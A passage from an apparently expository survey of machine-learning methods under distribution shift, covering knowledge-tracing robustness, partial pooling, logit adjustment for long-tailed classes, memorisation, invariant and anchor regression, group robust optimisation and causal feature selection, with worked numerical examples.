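All the methods in the stream comparison received new labels, but *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (Lee, Frenk and colleagues, 2025) measured how models' performance changes over time without retraining. Knowledge tracing uses a student's earlier answers to predict whether they will answer the next exercise correctly. The researchers used five school years of data from an online learning platform, from 2019–20 to 2023–24. They trained each model on samples from one year and tested it on that year and every later one.

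The most structured model, Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, assumes that a student has either mastered a skill or not. It has separate probabilities for knowing the skill at the start, learning it, forgetting it, guessing correctly and answering wrongly despite knowing it. Performance Factors Analysis is a logistic regression on counts of right and wrong answers. The other three models are a recurrent neural network and two attention models, one that identifies exercises by skill and one that identifies them individually. The table gives the researchers' fitted trends in ROC AUC, with the last column calculated from the other two.

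| Model | AUC in training year | Loss per year | Trend after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Knowledge Tracing | 0.842 | 0.010 | 0.80 |
| Performance Factors Analysis | 0.729 | 0.015 | 0.67 |
| Recurrent network | 0.743 | 0.020 | 0.66 |
| Attention, by skill | 0.879 | 0.028 | 0.77 |
| Attention, by exercise | 0.921 | 0.049 | 0.73 |

Bayesian Knowledge Tracing's performance declined least over time. Both attention models started ahead of it, but the fitted lines cross after about two years. Its observed decline also seemed to level off, ending at an AUC of about 0.82.

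Structure alone doesn't explain the ranking. Performance Factors Analysis also declined slowly, but it was so inaccurate at the start that the attention models were still more accurate after four years. The number of parameters doesn't explain the ranking either, because the recurrent network had nearly three times as many as the skill-based attention model and declined more slowly. Lee and colleagues suspect that attention picks up long-range patterns that hold in one year but not the next, such as the order in which a curriculum teaches skills, though they didn't test this directly.

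The attention models adapt to each student's answers, but they learned how to adapt from a single year of data. A model trained on many different student populations might degrade more slowly. The attention models keep the higher AUC if a platform can retrain every year, so the structured model has an advantage only if retraining is rare.

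## Which approach serves rare cases better?

Labels for rare cases arrive slowly, so a method has to draw on other cases, using a relation between the two that a designer wrote down or a network learned.

### Borrowing from other groups

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate the average severity of illness in a group with only n patients. Patients vary around their group's true average with variance σ², and the groups' true averages vary around the overall mean with variance τ². The average of the n patients is unbiased but noisy, while the overall mean is precise but ignores everything specific to the group. Partial pooling combines the two, giving the group's own average the weight

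n/(n + σ²/τ²)

and the overall mean the rest. With n = 5, σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.1, the weight is 5/(5 + 10), or one third. If the five patients average 0.6 above the overall mean, the estimate is 0.2 above it.

Across many such groups, partial pooling has an expected squared error of 0.067, compared with 0.2 for the group's own average and 0.1 for the overall mean. If all the variation is normally distributed, no other method has a lower expected squared error.

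For a group whose true average is a distance δ from the overall mean, the expected squared error is 0.022 + 0.44δ². This exceeds the 0.2 error of the group's own average when δ is more than 0.63, which is the case for about 5% of groups. At δ = 1 the error is 0.47. Five patients are too few to identify these groups reliably, because an average of five has a standard error of 0.45. The problem shrinks as records accumulate, and with 90 patients the group's own average has a weight of 0.9.

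An analyst can estimate τ², the variance of the true group means, from the data. If each group's average comes from five patients, the averages should have variance τ² + 0.2, so an observed variance of 0.3 gives an estimate of 0.1 for τ². But if most of the groups used are common ones, and rare groups differ more from the overall mean, this estimate will be too low for the rare groups and the method will pull them too far towards the mean.

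The pooled estimate is the posterior mean, so an in-context learner trained on many groups from this distribution would learn the same formula, but with τ² implicit.

### Correcting for class frequencies

If 99% of patients have a cold and 1% have a rare disease, a model that always predicts a cold is wrong only 1% of the time. Its balanced error, the average of the error rates for each class, is 50% because it misses every patient with the disease.

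Logit adjustment is a simple way to reduce balanced error. A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The adjustment subtracts the logarithm of each class's training frequency from its logit, which has the same effect as dividing the class's probability by that frequency.

Suppose 80% of patients with the disease have a certain symptom, compared with 2% of patients with a cold. A patient with the symptom has a 29% chance of having the disease, so an ordinary classifier predicts a cold. Dividing each probability by the frequency of its condition gives 0.29/0.01 = 29 for the disease and 0.71/0.99 = 0.72 for a cold, so the adjusted classifier predicts the disease. The adjusted classifier has a balanced error of (20% + 2%)/2 = 11%, but its ordinary error is about 2.2%, compared with 1% for the ordinary classifier, because it misdiagnoses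 2% of patients with colds, who make up 99% of all patients.

Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues proved in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (2020) that a training loss with logit adjustment is Fisher consistent for balanced error, meaning that a model that minimises the expected loss over the whole distribution also minimises balanced error. The result doesn't bound the error of a model trained on ten examples of a class.

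Some popular alternatives lack this property. Weight normalisation, for example, rescales each class's final-layer weights, on the assumption that rare classes end up with smaller ones. Menon and colleagues found that this was true when they trained with gradient descent with momentum, but not with Adam, another standard training algorithm. The table gives balanced error in per cent on four image datasets with many rare classes.

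| Dataset | Ordinary training | Weight normalisation, best setting | Logit-adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 27.2 | 21.5 | 22.3 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 61.6 | 58.8 | 56.1 |
| ImageNet-LT | 53.1 | 49.4 | 48.9 |
| iNaturalist | 38.7 | 34.1 | 33.6 |

Logit adjustment needs the class frequencies in the training data, and the survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) notes that such methods tend to fail without them. If the designer also knows the class frequencies in the test data, they can use the same method to target ordinary error on that data. At a specialist clinic where 30% of patients have the disease, a patient with the symptom has a 94% chance of having it.

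The method also assumes that each class looks the same in the training and test data. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) questions this for rare classes, because a few training examples may not represent the variety in the test data. The model's original probabilities must also be accurate, which *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) calls the calibration assumption. When the probabilities aren't accurate, *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues for dividing by the class frequencies implied by the model's own predictions instead of the true training frequencies.

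Adjusting the scores doesn't add information about what a rare class looks like. In *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023), a model that combined logit adjustment with a form of data augmentation was 62.4% accurate on the most common classes of CIFAR-100-LT and 26.1% accurate on the rarest. When every class was also sampled equally often during training, accuracy rose to 31.4% on the rarest classes but fell to 48.7% on the most common.

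### What rarity costs a pretrained network

A whole family of tasks can be rare in an in-context learner's pretraining. Suppose the family makes up a fraction λ of the pretraining prior, and all test tasks come from it in the family's usual proportions. Then no task is more than 1/λ times as common at test time as in pretraining, so χ² + 1 is at most 1/λ.

In the two-term bound from *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, the pretraining term is proportional to the square root of χ² + 1, which is at most 1/√λ for a family that makes up a fraction λ of the prior. If the family makes up 1% of the prior, the term grows by at most a factor of ten. Offsetting a tenfold increase would require a pretraining error 100 times smaller.

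Rarity also makes the ideal Bayesian predictor slower to recognise the family. If λ is 1% and each example in the prompt is twice as likely under the true family as under the alternatives, the odds start at 1 to 99 and double with each example. The true family becomes more likely than not after seven examples and reaches a probability of 91% after ten. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/λ. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves a more general result of this kind, provided the true task has positive weight in the prior.

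Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, show how much worse a network that only approximates the ideal predictor can do on a rare task. (They report using AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, which they then checked and revised.) Their predictors read a sequence and give probabilities for each next symbol. The ideal predictor is a Bayesian mixture of many possible sources of sequences. In Solomonoff induction, the mixture includes every source that a computer program can simulate, and sources with shorter programs get more weight.

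For a source with prior weight w, the ideal predictor's total squared error over the whole sequence is at most proportional to log(1/w), however long the sequence is. For a trained network, the bound is proportional to

log(1/w) + η/w

where η is the network's average excess log loss, in bits, over a whole sequence from the training mixture. For rare sources, the second term can be much larger than the first.

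Suppose one source always begins with a string that starts only 0.1% of training sequences. After this string, the network gives 50:50 predictions for the next 100 binary symbols, even though they are completely predictable. This adds 100 bits to the network's loss on that source but at most 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 bits to its average loss, so a benchmark that averages over all sources would barely register it. Li and Teng prove that errors of this size are possible for infinitely many sources, though not that ordinary training produces them.

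### Training on more of the rare family

Their Theorem 5 covers intermediate cases. If no source is more than C times as common at test time as in training, the average excess error over the best predictor for the test distribution is at most

0.69(√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))²

For a family that makes up a fraction λ of training, C is 1/λ, so a developer can strengthen the guarantee by collecting or generating more examples from that family. The table shows the bounds when a family starts at 1% of training and the developer replaces part of the original data with more examples from that family, assuming η stays at 1 bit. Each 50:50 guess about a predictable binary symbol adds 0.5 to the total error.

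| Training data | Bound for the rare family | Bound for the original mix of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original mix, 1% from the family | 110 | 0.7 |
| 10% replaced with the family | 17 | 1.4 |
| 50% replaced with the family | 4 | 4 |

Replacing a tenth of the data reduces the rare family's bound by a factor of more than six but only doubles the bound for the original mix. These are upper limits, calculated on the assumption that the network approximates the new mix as closely as the old one. The developer also has to know which rare family matters, which is the same sort of knowledge a structural prior requires.

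### Answers from the prompt or from the weights

A network can store a rare case in its weights during training or use it when it appears in the prompt. *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model with two predictors and a gate that learns which one to rely on for each input. One predictor uses only the new input and labels memorised in training. The other copies labels only from similar examples in the prompt.

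The memorised answer improves with every training example of the same input. With ten classes, consistent labels and the paper's estimator, which adds half a count to each class, its log loss is 1.39 after one example, 0.36 after ten and 0.04 after 100. The prompt-based predictor doesn't improve this way, because irrelevant examples in the prompt add noise. When four of the eight prompt examples are irrelevant and the other settings match the paper's illustration, its loss is between 0.13 and 0.70. The prompt-based predictor is therefore better after one training example, and the memorised answer is better after 100.

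To test this theory, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers on data in which five common classes supplied 90% of the examples and five rare ones supplied the rest. They then swapped the labels at test time, so that only the prompt gave the correct answers. As the training set grew from 64 examples to about a million, the transformers stopped using the prompt, first for common classes and later for rare ones. At intermediate sizes, the same network relied on memorised labels for common classes and on the prompt for rare ones. With 95 rare classes instead of five, the transformers kept using the prompt at larger training set sizes.

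Memorised facts can also override the prompt in a real language model. In one experiment, Gemini Nano 1, a model with 1.8 billion parameters, was fine-tuned on eight questions about where certain people live. When a prompt said that one of these people lived in an invented city, the original model always answered with that city, but the fine-tuned model sometimes gave the memorised city instead. This could be a problem for a rare group whose records have changed since training.

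A developer can retrieve similar labelled cases and put them in the prompt, but the benefit depends on how the model was trained. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, fine-tuned four open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on translation, database queries and semantic parsing. They varied the examples that accompanied each training case:

- With random examples, the models learned the task but gained little at test time from a closely related example. When one was available, they did worse than models fine-tuned without any examples.
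- With the most similar examples, the models used close matches well but were usually weaker when there were none. They were also more likely to copy an irrelevant answer.
- With a mixture, the models did well or competitively at every level of similarity. Some prompts in this mixture contained one similar example among random ones.

The study measured similarity to the prompt, not how rare each case was. But a rare case often has no close match in the records, so a model trained only on similar examples may perform worst when retrieval finds nothing useful.

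### Does a model have to memorise the tail?

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that fitting every training example can be the right choice when the data have a long tail, although statisticians usually warn against it because some examples are errors or flukes. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as photographs of different bird species from different angles. Many of these subpopulations appear only once in the training data.

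Memorising the label of a single example has almost no value if the example comes from a subpopulation so rare that it will never appear again. But it helps with future cases if the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of the population, where n is the number of training examples. The learner can't distinguish between these cases, so the safest way to avoid missing the useful examples is to memorise all such examples.

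Feldman proved that each one-off example a model fails to fit adds at least τ₁ to its expected error, where τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once in training (unrelated to the τ² of partial pooling). His numerical example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, each with a frequency inversely proportional to its rank. Then τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000, and about 17% of the training examples, or 8,500, are one-offs. If there are ten equally common classes, a model that guesses the labels of the one-offs gets about 7,650 wrong, which adds about 7 percentage points to its test error. The lowest possible error is about 15%.

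Methods that limit memorisation therefore reduce accuracy, mainly for rare groups. One such method is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect a model. In results that Feldman cites, training with differential privacy reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers.

The argument assumes that the rest of the data can't reveal the label of a one-off example. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how well such theoretical settings represent typical datasets, and warns that memorisation can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare features separately may also let a model combine them.

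Partial pooling agrees with this advice once we specify how similar the groups are, although the two seem opposed. With one patient and a within-group variance σ² of 1, the weight on that patient's result is 1/11 if the between-group variance τ² is 0.1, and 10/11 if τ² is 10. When groups have little in common, partial pooling comes close to memorising the single result.

Memorisation can't help with subpopulations that never appeared in training. In Feldman's example, about 17% of new cases come from such subpopulations. Guessing among ten classes gets nine tenths of these cases wrong, which accounts for the minimum error of 15%. Reducing that error would require knowing how these cases relate to familiar ones. A designer might supply that knowledge, as with the additive rule for a patient with both diabetes and an infection, or a network might learn it from other tasks.

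## Which approach resists correlations that reverse at test time?

Cases that are rare in training can become the most common at test time if a correlation reverses. Waterbirds, a standard test of this problem, contains photographs of landbirds and waterbirds whose background usually matches the bird. The background doesn't match in about 5% of its 4,795 training images, so a classifier that uses only the background gets those images wrong. If the pattern reverses and only 5% of backgrounds match, the same classifier is wrong on 95% of images.

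### Why direct causes are protected

In the two-feature hospital example, the number of tests corresponds to the background. Regression on both features had an error of 3.5 after the testing policy reversed, while the rule that used only X₁, the cause of the illness, kept its error of 1. Using only X₁ also protects against many shifts other than a reversed sign.

An intervention is a change in how a variable is generated, such as a new testing policy. Suppose Y = βX + ε, where X contains all the inputs, β is nonzero only for direct causes of Y, and the noise ε is independent of those causes. Interventions on the inputs don't change this equation, so the error from predicting Y with βX is always ε, and its variance stays the same.

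Any linear predictor bX other than the causal one, βX, has the error (β − b)X + ε. An opponent who can set the inputs can make (β − b)X as large as they like, so the worst-case risk has no limit. The causal coefficients therefore have the lowest worst-case risk of any linear predictor. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) starts from this result. Suppose a manager fixes X₂ at t for every patient, however ill. The two-feature regression then has a risk of 1.25 + 0.25t², or 26.25 at t = 10, while the rule that uses X₁ alone still has a risk of 1.

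This protection depends on several conditions:

- The equation for Y must stay the same. When the sign flipped in that equation instead, the X₁ rule had an error of 5.
- Any cause missing from the model must behave like noise. If polluted cities also have more smokers, a model without smoking attributes some of its effect to pollution, and goes wrong in a polluted city with few smokers.
- The inputs must be direct causes. If a pollutant causes illness only by inflaming the lungs, a drug that prevents the inflammation breaks the link between exposure and illness, but not the link between inflammation and illness.
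- Somebody must know which inputs are the causes, or find out from data.

### Finding the causes

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) finds causes by comparing environments, such as hospitals. It tests whether a regression on each subset of the inputs has the same coefficients and residual variance in every environment. It then discards the subsets that fail and keeps only the inputs that appear in every remaining subset.

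If each test wrongly rejects a stable subset at most 5% of the time, the selected inputs are all direct causes with probability at least 95%. The full set of direct causes is one of the subsets tested, and when it passes, no input outside it can appear in every subset that passes. The analyst doesn't need to know what differs between the environments, as long as the equation for Y is the same in all of them.

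However, the method may select no inputs. If two hospitals differ only in their testing policy (a = 1 and a = −1), Y has variance 2 at both. The empty subset then passes, so no input belongs to every passing subset. The table shows what happens if X₁ also has variance 4 instead of 1 at the second hospital.

| Inputs used | First hospital: weights; residual variance | Second hospital: weights; residual variance | Result |
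|---|---|---|---|
| None | –; 2 | –; 5 | Fails |
| X₁ | 1; 1 | 1; 1 | Passes |
| X₂ | 0.67; 0.67 | −0.83; 0.83 | Fails |
| Both | 0.5 and 0.5; 0.5 | 0.5 and −0.5; 0.5 | Fails |

With enough data, the method selects X₁, and it would do so even if both hospitals had a = 1. Regression on both inputs would then also pass, but X₁ would still be the only input common to all passing subsets. The method can therefore protect against a reversal that never occurred in training.

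Checking every subset quickly becomes impractical, because 30 inputs have more than a billion subsets. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that deciding whether any non-trivial linear invariant predictor exists is NP-hard, even with two environments. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem stays hard even when the data are sufficient to identify the right inputs, so the obstacle is computational. These are worst-case results, and a designer who can rule out most inputs in advance has far fewer subsets to check.

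### Choosing how large a shift to cover

Using only causes protects against interventions of any size, but real interventions are rarely that large, and the protection costs accuracy. Rothenhäusler and colleagues let the designer choose how much protection to buy. Their method needs an anchor, a variable from outside the system that makes the training data vary, such as which hospital a record came from. It splits each prediction error into the part that a linear function of the anchor can predict and the remainder, and then minimises

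mean square of the remainder + γ × mean square of the anchor part

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. As γ grows, the solution approaches that of instrumental variables regression, which recovers the causal coefficients if the anchor affects Y only through the inputs.

Suppose the testing policy is X₂ = Y + N₂ + A, where the anchor A is +1 at one training hospital and −1 at another of equal size. The best weight on X₂ is then 1/(2 + γ), and the weight on X₁ is one minus that. The table gives the prediction error when the shift in X₂ has a mean square of s, which is 1 in training.

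| Predictor | Weight on X₂ | s = 1 | s = 10 | s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares (γ = 1) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 11.67 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 10) | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.54 |
| X₁ alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Anchor regression with γ = 10 has the lowest worst-case error of any linear rule for shifts with s up to 10. Its error is lower than the causal rule's throughout that range, but higher at s = 100.

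Anchor regression's guarantee covers only shifts like those the anchor produced in training. It doesn't cover a reversed testing policy, which changes the coefficient on Y instead of adding something to X₂. The small weight on X₂ still helps in this case, though no theorem about shifts guarantees that it will. If the coefficient flips while s stays at 1, anchor regression has an error of 1.2, compared with 2.4 for least squares.

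Anchor regression also relaxes a condition on causal prediction by allowing the anchor to affect Y directly or through a hidden cause. In those cases, the method can't recover the causal coefficients, but it still protects predictions against larger shifts of the same kind.

### Learning stable features from images

These methods start with a list of meaningful inputs. Images don't provide one, since no single pixel records the shape of a bird. Invariant risk minimisation tries to learn the stable features from the image. It trains a network to produce features for which the same final classifier is optimal in every training environment. In practice, training penalises the gradient of each environment's risk with respect to that classifier. For a convex loss, this gradient is zero exactly when the classifier is optimal in that environment.

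*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* analyses when invariant risk minimization works. In its model, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment. The others, called environmental features, have averages that depend on both the label and the environment. If the inputs are a linear function of all these features, the method finds the best invariant predictor when there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, its solution relies on environmental features.

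A correlation can hold at every training hospital and still reverse at a new one. Suppose two environmental features average (3, 1) for ill patients at one hospital and (1, 3) at another, with the signs reversed for healthy patients and a variance of 1 throughout. Their sum looks stable because it averages 4 for ill patients and −4 for healthy ones at both hospitals. If the two classes are equally common, a classifier that uses the sum is wrong only 0.2% of the time. A stable feature that averages 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones gives an error of 16%, so minimizing training error favors the sum. At a new hospital where ill patients average (−2, −2), the sum is wrong 99.8% of the time.

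A third training hospital where ill patients average (1, 1) would show that the sum varies between hospitals, because it averages 2 there. But image data may have hundreds of environmental features, and few datasets come from hundreds of environments.

More environments may not be enough when the images are a nonlinear function of the features. The paper proves that a predictor can nearly minimise the penalised objective and almost match the ideal predictor on the training data, yet behave like an ordinarily trained one on nearly all inputs from sufficiently different environments. Its accuracy is close to zero if the environmental correlations reverse. This is possible because a flexible network can use stable features near the training data and other features elsewhere. The theorem shows that the objective barely penalises such a predictor, not that training will find it. Several proposed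 replacements for the objective have the same weakness, including one that penalises differences in risk between environments.

### Relying on an effect instead of a cause

Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, allow the equation for Y to change. They assume instead that some effect of Y keeps the same relation to Y in every environment.

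For example, suppose that at every hospital, patients with high exposure to a pollutant average 6 tests if they are ill and 2 if they are healthy. At a new hospital, high-exposure patients average 5 tests overall. If a fraction p of them are ill, then 6p + 2(1 − p) = 5, so p = 0.75, whatever the fraction was in training. Repeating the calculation at each level of exposure gives P(y|x) at the new hospital without any labels from it. This is the earlier calculation of an illness rate from a test's flag rate, done separately for each x.

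With L classes, the method generally needs L − 1 such effects, and they must distinguish between the classes. Goddard and Xiang also prove a bound on test error, with terms for how much the supposedly stable relation changes and how hard it is to estimate.

In two-class simulations where the equation for Y changed but the effect stayed stable, their classifiers were about 95% accurate, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network and 50% for a method that looks for an invariant equation for Y. They also tested their method on a tabletop optical instrument with known physics, where the task was to infer whether a green light's brightness was low, medium or high. The neural network version beat all the baselines in each of the three test environments. However, none of those baselines used the unlabelled test data, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of the causal assumption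 from the value of the extra information.

The method fails on the reversal that causal prediction handles. Suppose that only 25% of high-exposure patients at the new hospital are ill, and that the testing policy has reversed, so ill patients average 2 tests and healthy ones 6. The overall average is again 5, so the method again estimates that 75% are ill. If it predicts illness for all of these patients, it is wrong for three quarters of them. The unlabelled data look the same in both cases, so the designer has to know whether the cause or the effect is stable.

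### Protecting the worst group

Group robust optimisation minimises the loss on the worst group of training examples instead of the average loss. The designer defines the groups, such as the four combinations of bird type and background, but doesn't need a causal model. If only the proportions of the groups change at test time, the test risk is a weighted average of the group risks, so it can't exceed the highest of them. This guarantee holds even if the correlation between bird type and background reverses completely, but it doesn't cover new kinds of background.

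If a rule based on the bird's shape is wrong on 10% of the images in every group, ordinary training selects the background rule, which is wrong on only 5% of images overall. Group robust optimisation selects the shape rule instead, because the background rule is wrong on every image in the two mismatched groups.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that minimising the worst group's training loss fails when a large network can fit every training example. The loss is then close to zero in every group, which leaves little to reduce, but the network still makes many errors on new images from the rare groups. Stronger regularisation, through either a larger penalty on the weights or early stopping, prevents this perfect fit. It raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task,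 while average accuracy stayed high.

*In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues, 2024) reports Waterbirds results for classifiers trained on the output of DINOv2, a pretrained image network. Worst-group accuracy was 84.2% with ordinary training and 92.4% with group robust optimisation. But copying the label of the most similar training image reached 90.0% without any protection against the correlation. The paper attributes this to DINOv2 representing objects more strongly than backgrounds.

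Group labels are expensive, and the smallest group in the Waterbirds training set has only 56 images. Yao and colleagues describe Just Train Twice, which avoids the labels by training an ordinary model, then training again with more weight on the images the first model got wrong. The method assumes that these errors come mostly from the rare groups.

It may seem safer to drop the groups and prepare for every distribution within some distance of the training data. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that for classification this can lead straight back to the ordinary classifier. Suppose an opponent may reweight the training examples, as long as the chi-squared divergence from the original distribution is at most δ. The opponent puts as much extra weight as possible on the classifier's errors. For a classifier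 with training error R, this gives a worst-case error of

R + √(δR(1 − R))

up to a maximum of 1. The formula contains only the fraction of errors, not which examples they are, so it ranks classifiers in the same order as their training error until the worst case reaches 100%. The table applies it to the two bird classifiers.

| Classifier | Training error | Worst case, δ = 1 | Worst case, δ = 17 | Worst-group error |
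|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 5% | 27% | 95% | 100% |
| Shape | 10% | 40% | 100% | 10% |

A full reversal of the backgrounds has a divergence of about 17. A limit large enough to include it also allows a much stranger shift, in which all the weight falls on the 10% of images that the shape rule gets wrong. Protecting against every shift within the limit therefore favours the classifier that would fail if the backgrounds reversed. Hu and colleagues propose adding structural assumptions about the shift, such as fixed groups. Their result is specific to classification. In regression, this kind of robust training can change the predictor, but also makes it very sensitive to outliers.

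### When the prompt misleads

An in-context learner can adapt to a reversed correlation if its prompt contains labelled examples from the new environment. If the examples come from the old one, adaptation doesn't help. Suppose a prompt contains patients from the hospital with a = 1, and the new patient comes from the one with a = −1. Refitting the two-feature regression on n patients in the prompt gives an expected error of

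3.5 + 2/(n − 3)

which is 3.79 with 10 examples and 3.54 with 50. A longer prompt only brings the error closer to 3.5, the error of the original regression with no adaptation at all.

A developer can prepare a learner for such mismatches by training it on them. If 10% of the training queries come from a hospital whose policy is the opposite of the one in the prompt, the best linear weights on X₁ and X₂ for a prompt with a = 1 change from 0.5 and 0.5 to about 0.73 and 0.34. This reduces the error after a reversal from 3.5 to 2.3 and raises the error without one only from 0.5 to 0.56. If half the queries are mismatched, the best linear rule uses X₁ alone. The developer has then supplied, through the training data, much the same knowledge as a designer who removes X₂.

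Harutyunyan and colleagues tried this approach on Waterbirds. They first trained an 80-million-parameter transformer in the usual way, on prompts of up to 512 labelled images followed by a new one. It memorised the task instead of using the prompts, and its accuracy was much lower on birds with mismatched backgrounds. They then shuffled the order of the image features for each prompt, so that memorising the task no longer worked. They also drew the new images equally from all four groups, while 90% of the images in the prompt had matching backgrounds.

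The resulting model had higher worst-group accuracy than both ordinary training and group robust optimisation at almost every prompt length. Swapping the names of the two classes lowered its overall accuracy by only about 2 points. But it had learned to ignore only one particular background signal. When the researchers added a strong extra signal of the background to the image features, the model was right on every image with a matching background and wrong on every image with a mismatched one. When they asked it to predict the background instead of the bird, its worst-group accuracy was 9.3%.

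Training on more varied tasks helped unless the misleading signal was strong. The researchers built millions of prompts from pairs of animal and plant categories. In each prompt, they copied a random selection of features from one category to some members of the other to create a misleading correlation. The new model matched or beat the standard methods on unseen categories with 32 or more examples, and it beat them on Waterbirds, which it was not trained on. It failed completely on the version with the strong background signal, while the standard methods gave useful results with 32 or more examples. It performed well with added signals up to about 40% of the average size of the image features. These results fit the theory of in-context learning, in which guarantees depend on how well the pretraining tasks cover the test tasks.

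Harutyunyan and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may behave differently. They cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found in-context learning in language models is also vulnerable to shortcuts, but the models in those studies are now several generations old.

### Causal models against models trained to adapt

Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches directly in *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*, using synthetic data with 10 or 20 variables. Each model had to predict every variable from the others after an intervention that was not in its training data. The models used the same small networks but differed in their inputs and training. Some used only each variable's true causes, some used only its effects, some used both, and one learned the causal graph from data. Others used all the other variables as inputs, and the researchers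 trained one of these models on many different interventions so that it would adapt quickly to new ones.

The causal models did better than the others when training data were scarce, both immediately after an intervention and after adapting to a few examples. The advantage was larger in sparse graphs, where each variable has few causes and a model with access to all the variables has more misleading inputs. How well the models generalised also varied considerably with the amount of training data. The data suited the causal approach, because the models received the relevant variables directly and there were no hidden causes.

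A causal model adapts quickly because an intervention on one variable changes only one equation, so the model can update the network for that equation and leave the rest alone. In a model that predicts causes from their effects, the same intervention can make several networks wrong at once. If the intervention changes the equation for the outcome itself, the causal model's predictions of the outcome are wrong until new labels arrive, but it still has only one equation to relearn.

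## Which approach does better on real shifted data?

Unlike the simulations by Scherrer and colleagues, real data don't come with the true causes marked, so a designer has to infer them from published research and whatever columns the dataset contains.

### Ordinary training as a baseline

In a benchmark called DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) compared many training methods designed for data from several environments. The methods included invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation, which penalises differences in risk between environments. On image datasets, none of them systematically beat well-tuned empirical risk minimisation, which is ordinary training on the pooled data. Gardner and colleagues later found much the same for tabular data, according to Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*

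Pretrained networks can raise this baseline, as DINOv2 did on Waterbirds. But it's hard to know how unfamiliar the test images were to DINOv2, because its pretraining photographs may have included similar birds in similar places.

### Sixteen tasks with real shifts

Nastl and Hardt tested whether a designer who keeps only the causes of an outcome gets predictions that hold up better elsewhere. They used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset came with several domains, such as the racial groups in a task about diagnosing diabetes. They consulted published research and a medical practitioner to sort the features:

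- **Causal** features almost certainly affect the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects them. For diabetes, these were education, former smoking, sex and marital status.
- **Arguably causal** features include all the causal ones, plus those whose effect is uncertain or runs both ways. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, for example, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain.
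- **Anti-causal** features are effects of the outcome, such as the high blood pressure that diabetes can cause.

Under the strict definition, only 4 of 25 features qualified as causal in the diabetes task, and only 5 of 7,491 in a task about deaths in hospital.

The comparison covers boosted trees, several kinds of neural network and methods designed for robustness, each trained on every set of features. Each method had 50 tuning trials, and its settings were chosen by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. The table counts tasks, and differences within the error bars count as ties.

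| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Using all features gave the highest accuracy in both the training and test domains | 16 of 16 |
| Arguably causal features did at least as well as causal ones in both | 16 of 16 |
| Models with only causal features essentially predicted the most common label | 7 of 16 |
| Accuracy fell significantly less between domains with all features than with causal ones | 7 of 16 |
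| Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the test domain | 5 of 5 |
| Causal training methods improved on ordinary models with arguably causal features | 0 of 8 |

In one task, predicting hospital deaths, accuracy fell less with causal features, but only because the model predicted the most common label for everyone. Measuring only the change in risk favours such models, as it favoured the rule that predicted average severity for every patient.

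On their own, anti-causal features did no better than a constant prediction in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the test domain. They still helped when combined with the causes.

Nastl and Hardt also checked whether mistakes in their classification could explain the results. They removed single features from the causal sets, added single features to the arguably causal sets, and tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. Using all the features remained best in every task except predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. In that task, some models did better without the feature recording which skill the question tested, even though that feature is one of the clearest causes in the study. Algorithms that search for causes didn't help either. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of the six tasks where they ran it.

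### Why leaving out features can make a model less stable

Nastl and Hardt suggest a simple explanation. If the domains differ only in how common each combination of features is (covariate shift), the best classifier for one domain is also the best for the others. A model that comes close to the best classifier that uses all the features can then handle the shift without causal knowledge.

Leaving out a feature can turn this harmless shift into a harmful one. Suppose 10% of people without obesity have diabetes and 30% of people with it do, in every domain and at every level of education. A model that uses obesity as a feature predicts the right probability in every domain. A model that uses only education, trained where 20% of people have obesity, learns to predict 14%, which is too low in a domain where 60% have obesity and the correct figure is 22%. So even if education is a real cause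 of diabetes, a model that relies on it alone can fail when the rate of an omitted cause changes.

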